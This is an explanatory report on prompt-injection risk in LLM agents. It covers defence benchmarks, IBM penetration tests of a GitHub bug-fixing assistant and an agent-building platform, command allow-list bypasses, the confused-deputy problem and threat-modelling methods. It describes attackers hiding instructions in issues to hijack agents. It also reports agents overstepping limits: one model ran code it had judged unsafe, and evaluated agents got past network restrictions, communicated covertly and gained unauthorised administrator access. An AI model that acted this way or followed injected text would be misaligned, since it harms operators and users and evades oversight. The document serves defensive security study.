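The refund assistant also has to act on customers' requests, whereas a database never has to follow instructions contained in a surname. The assistant would be useless if it ignored every instruction in an email, because it should do what a customer asks when they write "please refund the lamp but not the bulbs".

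Because prompt injection has no known fix, David C advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains after they have done their best, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. David C adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. They are now rare because a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches. This suggests that developers shouldn't have to remember the safe method each time. A default can limit what an application does with a model's output, even though it can't separate instructions from data inside the model. For example, a refund library could refuse to run unless the developer's code, not the model, supplied the order number.

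David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a customer's email, the lamp shop's assistant could then do only what that customer could do alone. It could refund the customer's damaged order only if the website already let customers claim such refunds themselves. Otherwise, a member of staff would have to approve each refund, and the shop would save less time than it had hoped. The rule fits the view in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem."

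One objection is that models may become so resistant to prompt injection that the lack of a fix hardly matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

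This is real progress, and it means INFUSE, whose newest models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably overstates the danger to products that use the best current models. But a clean record doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent trials fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, or about 2.3% for 129 trials. The lamp shop might well accept that risk because it has a £100 cap in its code, but a bank whose agent could move any sum probably shouldn't.

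### Filters that use a second model

Some teams add a second model to check the first. Fourteen of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study had added checks on whether their agents' actions were correct, including validator agents and models that judged another model's output. But a checking model also reads the attacker's text, or output that the text has influenced, and its verdict is still a prediction, which can be wrong.

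Nguyen and colleagues used two widely available safety models, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, to filter everything the agent read. About 44% of attacks succeeded, compared with 58.2% without a defence. The makers designed these models to filter conversations rather than text buried in files and program output, so a purpose-built filter could do better. Deep and colleagues' input filter combined a list of forbidden patterns with a second model specifically for detecting injections. It failed after 39 rounds, sooner than the plain rule in the prompt.

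INFUSE also gives a rough measure of how well a model can judge whether an agent has gone wrong. It used GPT-4o-mini to score the runs, and the model gave the same verdict in 90.2% of the 388 runs it judged twice. In a separate sample, human reviewers found 60 runs in which the agent had acted on the injected text, and GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of them. A majority vote among three models from different companies found about 95% of the cases that humans had identified. The sample contained unusually many hard cases, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these figures don't describe every checker. They suggest, however, that one inexpensive model is a poor final safeguard.

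### False facts and the right check

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) at Amazon independently tested seven defence configurations, mostly built on other groups' published methods. Their attacks tampered with the agent's existing task, in one case a refund, rather than giving it a new one.

In that case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99. It may simply include a demand for that amount, but it may also include a misstatement of the refund policy or a claim that the recorded figure leaves out a repair allowance. An agent that relies on such a claim will refund too much while apparently doing its job.

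Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 cases of this kind, set in office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace, and ran them on five models. They measured how often attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
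| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Uses a model to remove suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks tool requests against a policy that a model writes | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or other evidence supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
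| CaMeL | Takes important values, such as amounts, only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

A model-based filter can be worth having. DRIFT's isolator cut successful attacks by more than half without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed. But it worked much better against commands than against false facts. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when the planted text stated what the agent should do, and 12.1% of the time when it misstated the current facts. A filter designed to catch suspicious instructions has little to detect in a false statement that a refund of $1,074.99 has been authorised.

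The same difference may explain why marking text as data helped much more in INFUSE, where it lowered attack success by 32.5 percentage points, than it did here. Most of INFUSE's attacks contained instructions for the agent, and labeling text as data can help a model not follow instructions in it. A false amount in a buyer's evidence is already data, so the label doesn't indicate that the amount is false.

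Progent's poor result shows that a check can fail even when code carries it out. The attacks generally used tools that the tasks needed anyway and changed a detail, such as an amount, an access level or the text of an email. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked eight of 116 harmful requests. The lamp shop's £100 cap would likewise let through a £60 refund on a £38 lamp, so the developer would need another line that compares the amount with the price in the order record.

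CaMeL applies that idea to every important value. It stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents could then complete only about one ordinary task in eight. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for their own environments, and other policies might interfere less. Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Progent and CaMeL for command-line agents. Neither version measurably reduced attacks, though the researchers caution that this result applies only to their adaptations. Protecting a single refund tool is easier than building a general-purpose defence, because the developer knows which field holds the price.

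### What a passed test says about the next run

Testing a few cases in conventional code can tell a developer about many others. If the refund cap handles £99, £100 and £101 correctly, the developer has good reason to think it will handle £250, because the program applies the same comparison to every amount. The same input also normally gives the same result each time.

A model can make different tool requests in response to two emails that mean the same thing, and under common settings it can produce different outputs for the same email on different days. A developer who tries 100 emails and sees no failures has therefore tested only a sample of the model's behavior. By the rule of thumb above, the failure rate could still be 3%, and that estimate assumes the test emails resemble what customers will send.

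Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a task has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose 5% of emails are so confusing that the agent gets every step wrong, and it handles the rest perfectly. Each step then works 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. At the other extreme, if no two steps fail on the same email, only half the tasks succeed. An agent that notices a mistake and tries again can beat these figures, as one IBM team found when its agent kept working on an IT alert until the alert cleared. Developers therefore need to test whole tasks to find out how often they succeed.

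### Attackers get more than one attempt

Attackers also benefit from repetition, because sending a hundred emails to the lamp shop costs almost nothing. If each email independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Measured attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than this calculation suggests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them keep failing. A developer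 who looked only at the 4.7% would still greatly underestimate the risk from repeated attempts.

Attacks succeed more often as attackers learn. In Deep and colleagues' test of security rules placed at the start and end of the prompt, attacks leaked something 0.4% of the time over the first 25 rounds and 3.8% over the whole campaign. The increase came suddenly after a long period with almost no leaks, so a team that stopped testing after 25 rounds would have seen no sign of it.

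Fixed lists of attacks can mislead for the same reason. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites an earlier study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks designed for each specific defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer defences that check an agent's actions had mostly been tested only against fixed lists. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, acknowledges that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. A model that does well on these tests may be very safe, but its competitors may be too, so the tests no longer help a developer choose between them.

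### Changes of setting and of model

A test result applies to the whole system tested, including the software around the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%.

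Nguyen and colleagues found a similar dependence when they took attacks that had worked in their own test software and tried them on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 worked again. This doesn't prove that the commercial agents are safer overall, because the researchers didn't retry the attacks that had failed in the test software, and some of those might have worked on the commercial agents.

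The model can also change while the developer's code stays the same. When developers or suppliers update a conventional program, they can usually read what changed. A model's supplier can list new test results, but nobody can list every input that the new version will handle differently.

New versions of a model often resist injection better. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time and against the later GPT-5.4 only 12.6%. But the rate for Google's small Flash-Lite model rose from 17.6% in version 2.5 to 41.9% in a preview of version 3.1, even though the newer version completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 67.5%. The two versions didn't face exactly the same attacks, but the gap is wide enough that a team upgrading for better answers should test for injection again.

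A model update can improve one safety property and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every published test of prompt injection. However, in tests of agents without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A deployer who tested only for prompt injection would have missed the lower refusal rate.

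Developers can reduce surprises by asking for a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one, but this protects them only until the provider retires that version. Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of name, and Anthropic retired the dated version of Claude 3 Haiku they were testing before they could measure how well it worked without attacks. A shop that depended on that version would have had to switch models and test everything again.

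## Why user approval and existing infrastructure protect less than developers expect

A team that doesn't trust its model can still rely on protections around it, such as a person who approves the work, a list of permitted commands, a well-run cloud platform and staff who watch for intruders. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), describes how well these protections worked in two penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Their team at IBM Research ran the tests in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Unusually, the testers asked the developers afterwards what protection they had relied on.

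### An assistant that fixes reported bugs

One of the products worked on GitHub, a site where developers keep code in projects called repositories. Anyone who can see a public repository can usually report a bug by opening an *issue*, and other people can comment on it. The assistant did nothing until one of the repository's developers put a special tag on an issue. Then the process ran as follows:

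1. The application sent the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents.
2. The agents looked for the faulty code and described a remedy, such as adding a check at a certain line.
3. A majority vote or an LLM chose among their answers, and the application posted the winner as a comment.
4. If a developer had also asked for edits, further agents wrote the new code, an LLM chose one version, and a person could accept or reject it.

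The agents could read files and use a terminal tool, which ran a restricted set of commands on the company's cloud servers.

Eykholt and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker: an owner, who could change the repository's code and tag issues, and a contributor, who could only read the code, open issues, and wait for an owner to tag one. The agent read what the contributor wrote, even though the contributor had only about as much power as a customer writing to the lamp shop.

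That was enough to corrupt a fix, because the assistant didn't try to reproduce reported bugs. It compared the error messages in the issue with the code, and when the two disagreed, it often relied on the issue. An attacker could therefore invent an error, have the assistant alter its working copy to match, and so influence the recommended fix. The assistant was also open to the public and replied in detail when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own repositories before trying someone else's.

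Either attacker could also take over the assistant's *container*, the supposedly isolated environment in which it ran. Instructions in an issue led the assistant to run the testers' commands, which connected the container to a server the testers controlled. From the container they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribers' repositories, so a bug report on one project could expose the code of another.

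### A platform for building agents

The other product, part of an AI service, let users assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools, test them and publish them at a public web address. The attacker in this test was an ordinary user, and the testers wanted to know whether that user could get from their own agent into the underlying platform. They didn't count the ability to build a harmful agent as a flaw.

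Two tools made this possible by running Python code on the platform's servers. One ran code that the model wrote. When the testers asked for code that would connect to their own server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool ran code that the user supplied. Its debugging page ran that code without involving the model, so even a perfectly cautious model would have made no difference. Inside the container, the testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and outgoing connections were not restricted. Files also persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

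The platform had few restrictions because its developers saw it as a playground and assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Development tools often allow this much freedom, and for good reason. But the safeguards users add to an agent protect the people who talk to it, and only the platform's developers could protect the platform from its users.

### How far two tests can be trusted

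Tests of two products by one company's researchers can't show how common these weaknesses are. The researchers test products regularly and may have written about these two because the results were striking. The account gives no success rates and doesn't name the products' makers. The GitHub assistant ran on open-source models available in 2025, and newer models tend to resist injection better.

The testers had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. Eykholt and colleagues say this *white-box* access only saved time. That seems right for the corrupted fixes, because an attacker needed only the assistant's public replies. Bypassing the terminal tool's restrictions without having read them would have taken more guesswork, and the testers don't report trying this.

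The developers' explanations also call for some caution. They gave them after the testers had broken in, so they may have been justifying their choices in hindsight, and the paper quotes only one answer directly. Lee and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of how developers think, but the penetration tests are better evidence of whether that thinking was right, because the testers attacked the systems built on it.

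### Tagging an issue as consent

The assistant's developers said that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent."

This is roughly how consent works in conventional software. Someone who presses a button marked "Export" accepts whatever the developer has already decided the export function will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can decide whether to grant them when installing it. An analyst can also read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent works out its actions after it has the task, so a repository owner who applied the tag was agreeing to actions nobody had yet chosen.

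Owners also couldn't see everything they were approving. The testers found ways to hide text in an issue so that it didn't appear on the page but still reached the assistant. An owner who read every visible word could still have tagged a malicious issue.

The owner had another chance to object when the finished fix came up for review. That review might catch a bad fix, but it comes too late to stop anything the assistant did while producing one. People also tend to approve requests without much thought once they have seen enough of them, but here even an attentive reviewer could not have stopped commands that had already run. The testers also reached storage that held other subscribers' code, and the tag could not count as consent from those subscribers.

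A tag can work better if it permits less. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training unit, describes a similar assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Only people with write access can start it, and it ignores comments from anyone else. It can add code only to branches separate from the main version, and the person who asked for a change can't approve it. Starting this agent authorises a draft, which a person can sensibly agree to in advance. GitHub also filters hidden characters out of the input, though Microsoft says only that this reduces the chance of hidden instructions.

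### A list of permitted commands

The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands on a list. The developers had compiled the list from the commands that agents used most in benchmark tests, leaving out any that the developers thought were dangerous. They also banned risky options for some of the listed commands and stopped the agent from redirecting a command's output, for example into a file. This was a serious attempt at *least privilege*, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task needs.

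The list of permitted commands failed because it controlled which programs the assistant could start, but not what those programs did next. Some familiar programs have little-known features that start other programs. In one case the developers had blocked such a feature but missed a close equivalent in the same program. Commands that matched the permitted list also skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

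System administrators met this problem long before agents existed. Lucas (2013) raised it in *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*, a post to the mailing list for sudo, which lets people run selected commands with an administrator's rights. A rule meant to stop certain programs from starting others seemed to Lucas as easy to get around as a list of forbidden commands. Lucas asked whether the only safe way was to apply the restriction to every program and then list the exceptions.

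A list with gaps was more tolerable on such a system because the people it restricted were usually colleagues with named accounts and something to lose. The GitHub assistant's list had to be effective against anyone who could open an issue.

More recent tests suggest that the assistant's developers weren't unusually careless. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) examined the command checks of eight coding agents and found that all eight let through permitted commands that had forbidden effects. Li also counted 171 public security advisories about ways around such checks between July 2025 and October 2026.

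Lists of forbidden commands also do badly. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) collected 1,709 of them from projects on GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% didn't fully block the operations they were meant to block. Some developers had overlooked lesser-known commands. Others had left out versatile programs because they wanted the agent to use them. Versatile programs are a problem for lists of permitted commands too, because permitting a program for one purpose usually permits its other uses.

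These lists can still prevent some accidents. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe rules that block certain command patterns as "guardrails against accidents", and note that such rules apply to the agent's request, not to the processes it starts. An agent about to delete a folder by mistake will probably use the obvious command, which a list can block, but an attacker will look for a command the list's author didn't think of.

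### Infrastructure that had been safe before

The developers also trusted the cloud platform because it had already hosted other applications, but those applications did a fixed set of things. For example, a program that resizes photographs might run in a container with access to all of the company's file storage. Nobody may ever notice, because the program never uses that access. If the same container later runs an agent that can execute commands, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to reach the storage.

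GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this change in the company's automation service, where by default all the parts of a job can reach the same files, passwords and network. GitHub's engineers call this a feature for conventional automation because it makes the parts fast and easy to combine. If one of the parts is an agent, a single injected instruction could put everything they share at risk. GitHub therefore assumes that its agents will try to misuse whatever they can reach, and keeps passwords and access keys out of their containers.

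Infrastructure can fail in this way without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate, restricted environments but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and get around the network restrictions, risks that are easy to miss when programs use such a service only to fetch packages. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

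However, the leftover certificates and the files that persist between users, both of which the IBM team found, would be faults in any application, with or without agents. An intruder who had found a way to run code in a conventional product on the same platform could have exploited them too. The platform's good record may have meant only that nobody had got that far. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants similarly judged the risk of poisoning by how few attempts at abuse they had seen. Agents that run code on request removed the hardest step of the attack, which made the old faults matter much more.

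### Monitoring that looked for outsiders

The existing cloud environments had logging and monitoring meant to detect unusual behaviour. For conventional applications, it makes sense for these systems to consider where a request comes from. An unknown outside address trying to open an internal database probably belongs to an intruder, while an internal service reading from storage is probably operating normally.

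The agents were internal services, so the monitoring system trusted the address their actions came from. An attacker could submit text as an ordinary issue, and nothing the agent did in response raised an alarm. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. The lamp shop's payment company would have the same difficulty, because a refund request from the shop's server would not show that a fraudster's email had prompted it.

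The developers also didn't always log the agent's reasoning, the actions it chose and the results it got back. Without those records, staff who did notice something odd would have struggled to find out why it happened. David C suggests recording tool use and perhaps the model's full input and output, and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed. That could have helped with the GitHub assistant, because attackers who practised on their own repositories would still have been using the company's servers, and their failures would have been in its logs.

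The testers attacked a separate copy of the GitHub assistant to avoid disrupting the live service, whose monitoring might have caught more. But the weakness they describe is in the monitoring's criteria for what to trust, which would presumably be the same in both.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers have called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

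One customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging information. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler was a deputy with two sets of permissions, its own and the customer's, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check file names because customers had good reasons to write to other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new file appeared. The GitHub assistant's developers faced much the same endless task with their list of commands.

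Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. Customers would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. Since they couldn't hand over a capability they didn't have, the compiler could never mistakenly use its own authority on their behalf.

Hardy also asks when the compiler's code, which was correct when it was written, became wrong. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler permission to write to the directory, even though nobody had changed the code that did the damage. Similarly, the cloud platform in the IBM tests became more dangerous when an agent was added, although the platform itself may not have changed.

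The GitHub assistant fits the confused deputy pattern well, because a contributor induced it to use its access to storage that no contributor could read. The platform for building agents fits less well. Its tool builder ran the user's code in an environment with too much access, so the user hardly needed to trick a program into misusing its own access.

An agent is harder to protect than a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences: a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt; the authority it uses may come through a chain of people, services and other agents; and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request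 to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had only asked for a summary. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority, so the models are especially easy to mislead when they act as deputies. Developers can fix a program like Hardy's compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

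Hardy's remedy still works outside the model. If the assistant's container had had access to only one repository, no issue could have led it to another subscriber's code. This wouldn't have prevented the corrupted fixes, because proposing changes to that repository was the assistant's job. The authority an agent needs for its work can still be misused, even after a developer removes the rest.

### Old weaknesses and new routes to them

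Eykholt and colleagues hold that many weaknesses in agents are already familiar from other systems, and vulnerability records support this. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used for AI. An attack depended on something the model did in only 41 of them, about 1.4%. Even most of these were of a familiar type, since 65.9% were injection or execution weaknesses, where a program runs text it shouldn't. In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or expressions that the model had written.

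The 1.4% probably understates the model's part in attacks on finished products. Many of the components are libraries with no reason to call a model, and the researchers left out doubtful cases. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in specific software. If a false bug report leads an assistant to recommend a bad fix, there may be no faulty line of code to report.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a position between the two views. It traces eleven real attacks on agents to breaches of established security principles. All eleven, for example, let information flow where it shouldn't have. But the paper argues that the usual ways of enforcing those principles don't fit agents well, because they require someone to specify in advance what a program may do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project, which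 requires permission to write one comment there. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and it may already have read text from an attacker. Nobody has a reliable method for turning such requests into exact permissions as they come in.

This is a strong argument about general-purpose agents, which may be given any task. It is weaker for the two products in the IBM tests. The GitHub assistant only had to read a repository and suggest a change, so its developers could have worked out in advance that it never needed another subscriber's code. The platform's users could build almost anything, but none of their agents needed the platform's certificates. The worst results of both tests therefore came from old mistakes with known remedies. Conventional security does lack a ready answer for the assistant's tendency to rely on a stranger's bug report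 over the code it was reading.

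## What threat modelling methods find and miss

The worst weaknesses in the IBM tests had known fixes, so the developers might have caught them by going through their design item by item, as a structured method requires. How much such a method helps depends on which questions it includes and on whether the developer's diagram contains the information needed to answer them.

### Three methods on one company's system

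Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat modelling methods adapted to AI on the system mentioned earlier that turns customers' emails into market reports. A small company owns the system and rents its model through Microsoft's cloud. The system reads the emails and their PDF attachments, checks for duplicates, prepares each customer's records and writes each customer a tailored report. The researchers analysed only the four of its ten processes that use an LLM, and the data going in and out of them.

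The first method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by researchers at Ericsson. It sorts a system's assets into data, models, environment and processes, and has a ready-made list of STRIDE threats and remedies for each group. The analyst decides which group a component belongs to and goes through that group's list.

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) organises the work by attack surface instead. Its name stands for attacks on the dataset, the model and the input. The analyst starts with a standard diagram of the steps in building and deploying an AI product, deletes those the team didn't take, and notes which attacks from a list could affect each remaining step.

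*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, a software tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user names the asset and property that matter most, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and then draws the system with special symbols for AI components. The tool looks up each symbol in catalogues of known attacks on AI. The user keeps the threats that seem relevant, and the tool suggests countermeasures.

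Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for LLM applications:

| OWASP category (2025) | STRIDE-based list | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (running up excessive model use) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
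| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Of the nine categories that applied, the STRIDE-based list raised three and the other two methods raised four each. If a method didn't raise a category, that doesn't prove it missed a real weakness, because nobody attacked the system to find out which weaknesses it had. For example, a program that writes market reports may not have much agency to restrict. But misinformation is an obvious risk for a product whose purpose is to inform its customers.

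### Prompt injection and STRIDE

The Ericsson researchers' method missed prompt injection, which is odd for a system that reads strangers' emails. They wrote the method for 6G mobile networks, and its AI threats are the older attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning, membership inference and evasion. Evasion is close to prompt injection, since Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe it as manipulating outside input to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. They presumably didn't count it as prompt injection because they counted only clear matches with OWASP's categories. An analyst who already knew about prompt injection could have filed it under evasion, but one who didn't would more likely have thought of spam that slips past a filter.

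STRIDE can accommodate prompt injection, which Kumar and colleagues classify as elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, reinterprets STRIDE's six categories and uses them to classify threats in several scenarios. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines the categories, so that tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models and repudiation becomes the inability to trace an output to its source. This work shows that people who already know the threats can classify them with STRIDE, but not that STRIDE would help anyone else find them. To validate its framework, *STRIDE-AI* ran 50 hostile prompts three times each against one chatbot in a sandbox, which tested the chatbot rather than whether the framework helps developers.

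*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary STRIDE more directly. Microsoft's STRIDE-based threat modelling tool was given the design of VulnBank, a banking application deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training. The tool identified threats corresponding to 35 of the 63 known vulnerabilities. It did well on conventional ones, including all of those in session management, but found none of the ten in the bank's AI customer support. Because the tool derives its threats from a fixed library, a person using STRIDE might have found some of the ten, but probably only if they knew what to look for.

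### What a data flow diagram leaves out

Missing list entries are fairly easy to add. But all three methods missed five categories, and the deeper cause seems to be the diagram the analyst works from, which shows elements and the data that flows between them.

A diagram of the lamp shop's refund assistant has an arrow from the model to the payment code. The arrow looks the same whether the code accepts any sum or holds back refunds above £100, and the model's box looks the same whether the model issues refunds or only suggests them to a clerk. Excessive agency depends on what the model is allowed to decide, which the diagram doesn't record.

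Another arrow in the diagram represents the assistant's reply to the customer. Suppose the reply wrongly promises ninety days for returns, and she waits until day sixty to post the lamp back. She is harmed because she relied on the reply, but the diagram doesn't show what she does after receiving it.

The remaining three categories get lost in similar ways:

- Improper output handling means that other software uses the model's output without checking it. The arrow shows where the output goes but not what the receiving program does with it.
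- The system prompt usually sits inside a process, so the diagram may have no separate element to remind the analyst that it could leak.
- Supply chain risks come from the model's supplier, software libraries and other outside parts. A diagram of the running system doesn't show where its parts came from.

The researchers may have made this worse by looking only at the LLM processes and their data flows. An unchecked output does its damage in the next process, which might not use an LLM.

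The diagram has no special place for prompt injection either, but two methods found it because it was on their lists. Adding excessive agency to those lists would certainly get it mentioned too. But both methods flagged prompt injection in all four LLM processes, from the one that opens customers' PDFs to the one that prepares existing records, and they could flag excessive agency in every process in the same way. To tell which processes were dangerous, the analyst would have to find out what each could do without approval.

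Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues therefore want threat models to show where a wrong output could travel, who has to check it or act on it, and where relying on it too much becomes dangerous. For the refund assistant, three notes on the diagram could show this: the payment credentials work for any sum, nobody reads the replies before they go out, and customers act on them. The researchers propose this as future work and haven't tested it. Microsoft already lists overreliance among the risks that a threat model for AI should cover.

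### What the company's developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the three methods and their results, then rated each method on a six-point scale. One wrote that "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener" and that the team wouldn't have caught data leaks through cloud services on its own. This person worked on a product that takes in emails and attachments from outside the company, so their incomplete understanding of its risks was a serious problem, which a list of threats helped to correct.

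None of the seven had applied the methods, so their ratings of how much effort each method would take were guesses, and the survey can't show whether the team would have produced that list without the researchers. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question, but they had read that it had the broadest coverage.

Their other ratings didn't follow coverage. The STRIDE-based list scored higher than ADMIn for revealing threats the team would otherwise have missed, even though only ADMIn included prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that much of ADMIn seemed irrelevant to a company that doesn't build its own models, and that the STRIDE-based list described its threats in more detail. A developer who chooses a method by how useful its report looks could easily end up with one that leaves out the main threat to their product.

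All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve people's behaviour, which matches the gap in the table.

### How ThreatFinderAI did with beginners

ThreatFinderAI's developers tested it with users in 2024. Four experts in security and data science first drew up a threat model for a platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it, and identified 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and used the tool on the same platform. According to the experts, four of the seven, including two data scientists and a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats.

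That is a good result for beginners, but the test favoured the tool. Its catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had identified, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would have missed none of those. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to discard the less relevant threats, but don't report how many irrelevant ones participants kept. Usability scores for the tool also varied widely, from 45 to 85 out of 100. The clinical platform wasn't an LLM application, so the test provides little evidence about whether beginners would find prompt injection.

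### Assumptions that come in before the analysis

Von der Assen and colleagues also used the tool on a planned LLM application. A legal advice company wanted a model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files. The company's expert chose confidentiality as the main goal and customer data as the main asset. Errors in the letters seemed less critical, because a legal advisor would check each one. The case files came from an outside service, so the team didn't treat them as critical to the company.

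The tool filtered its suggestions to fit these choices. The team ended up with two new threats to address, a leak through the prompt and a leak through the output. But the model would also read the case files, which came from outside and were therefore a possible route for indirect prompt injection. The advisor's check was also an assumption. It is a risky one if the letters are nearly always right, because that accuracy invites the over-reliance that worried Thurner and colleagues' participants.

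The tool then ran 100,000 simulations to estimate the financial cost of the remaining risks. Its middle estimate for lost customers was 1,822,151 Swiss francs. This figure is less precise than it looks because it rests on guesses that the company would suffer between zero and five such losses in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 francs each. The total excluded any threat that the team had filtered out at the start.

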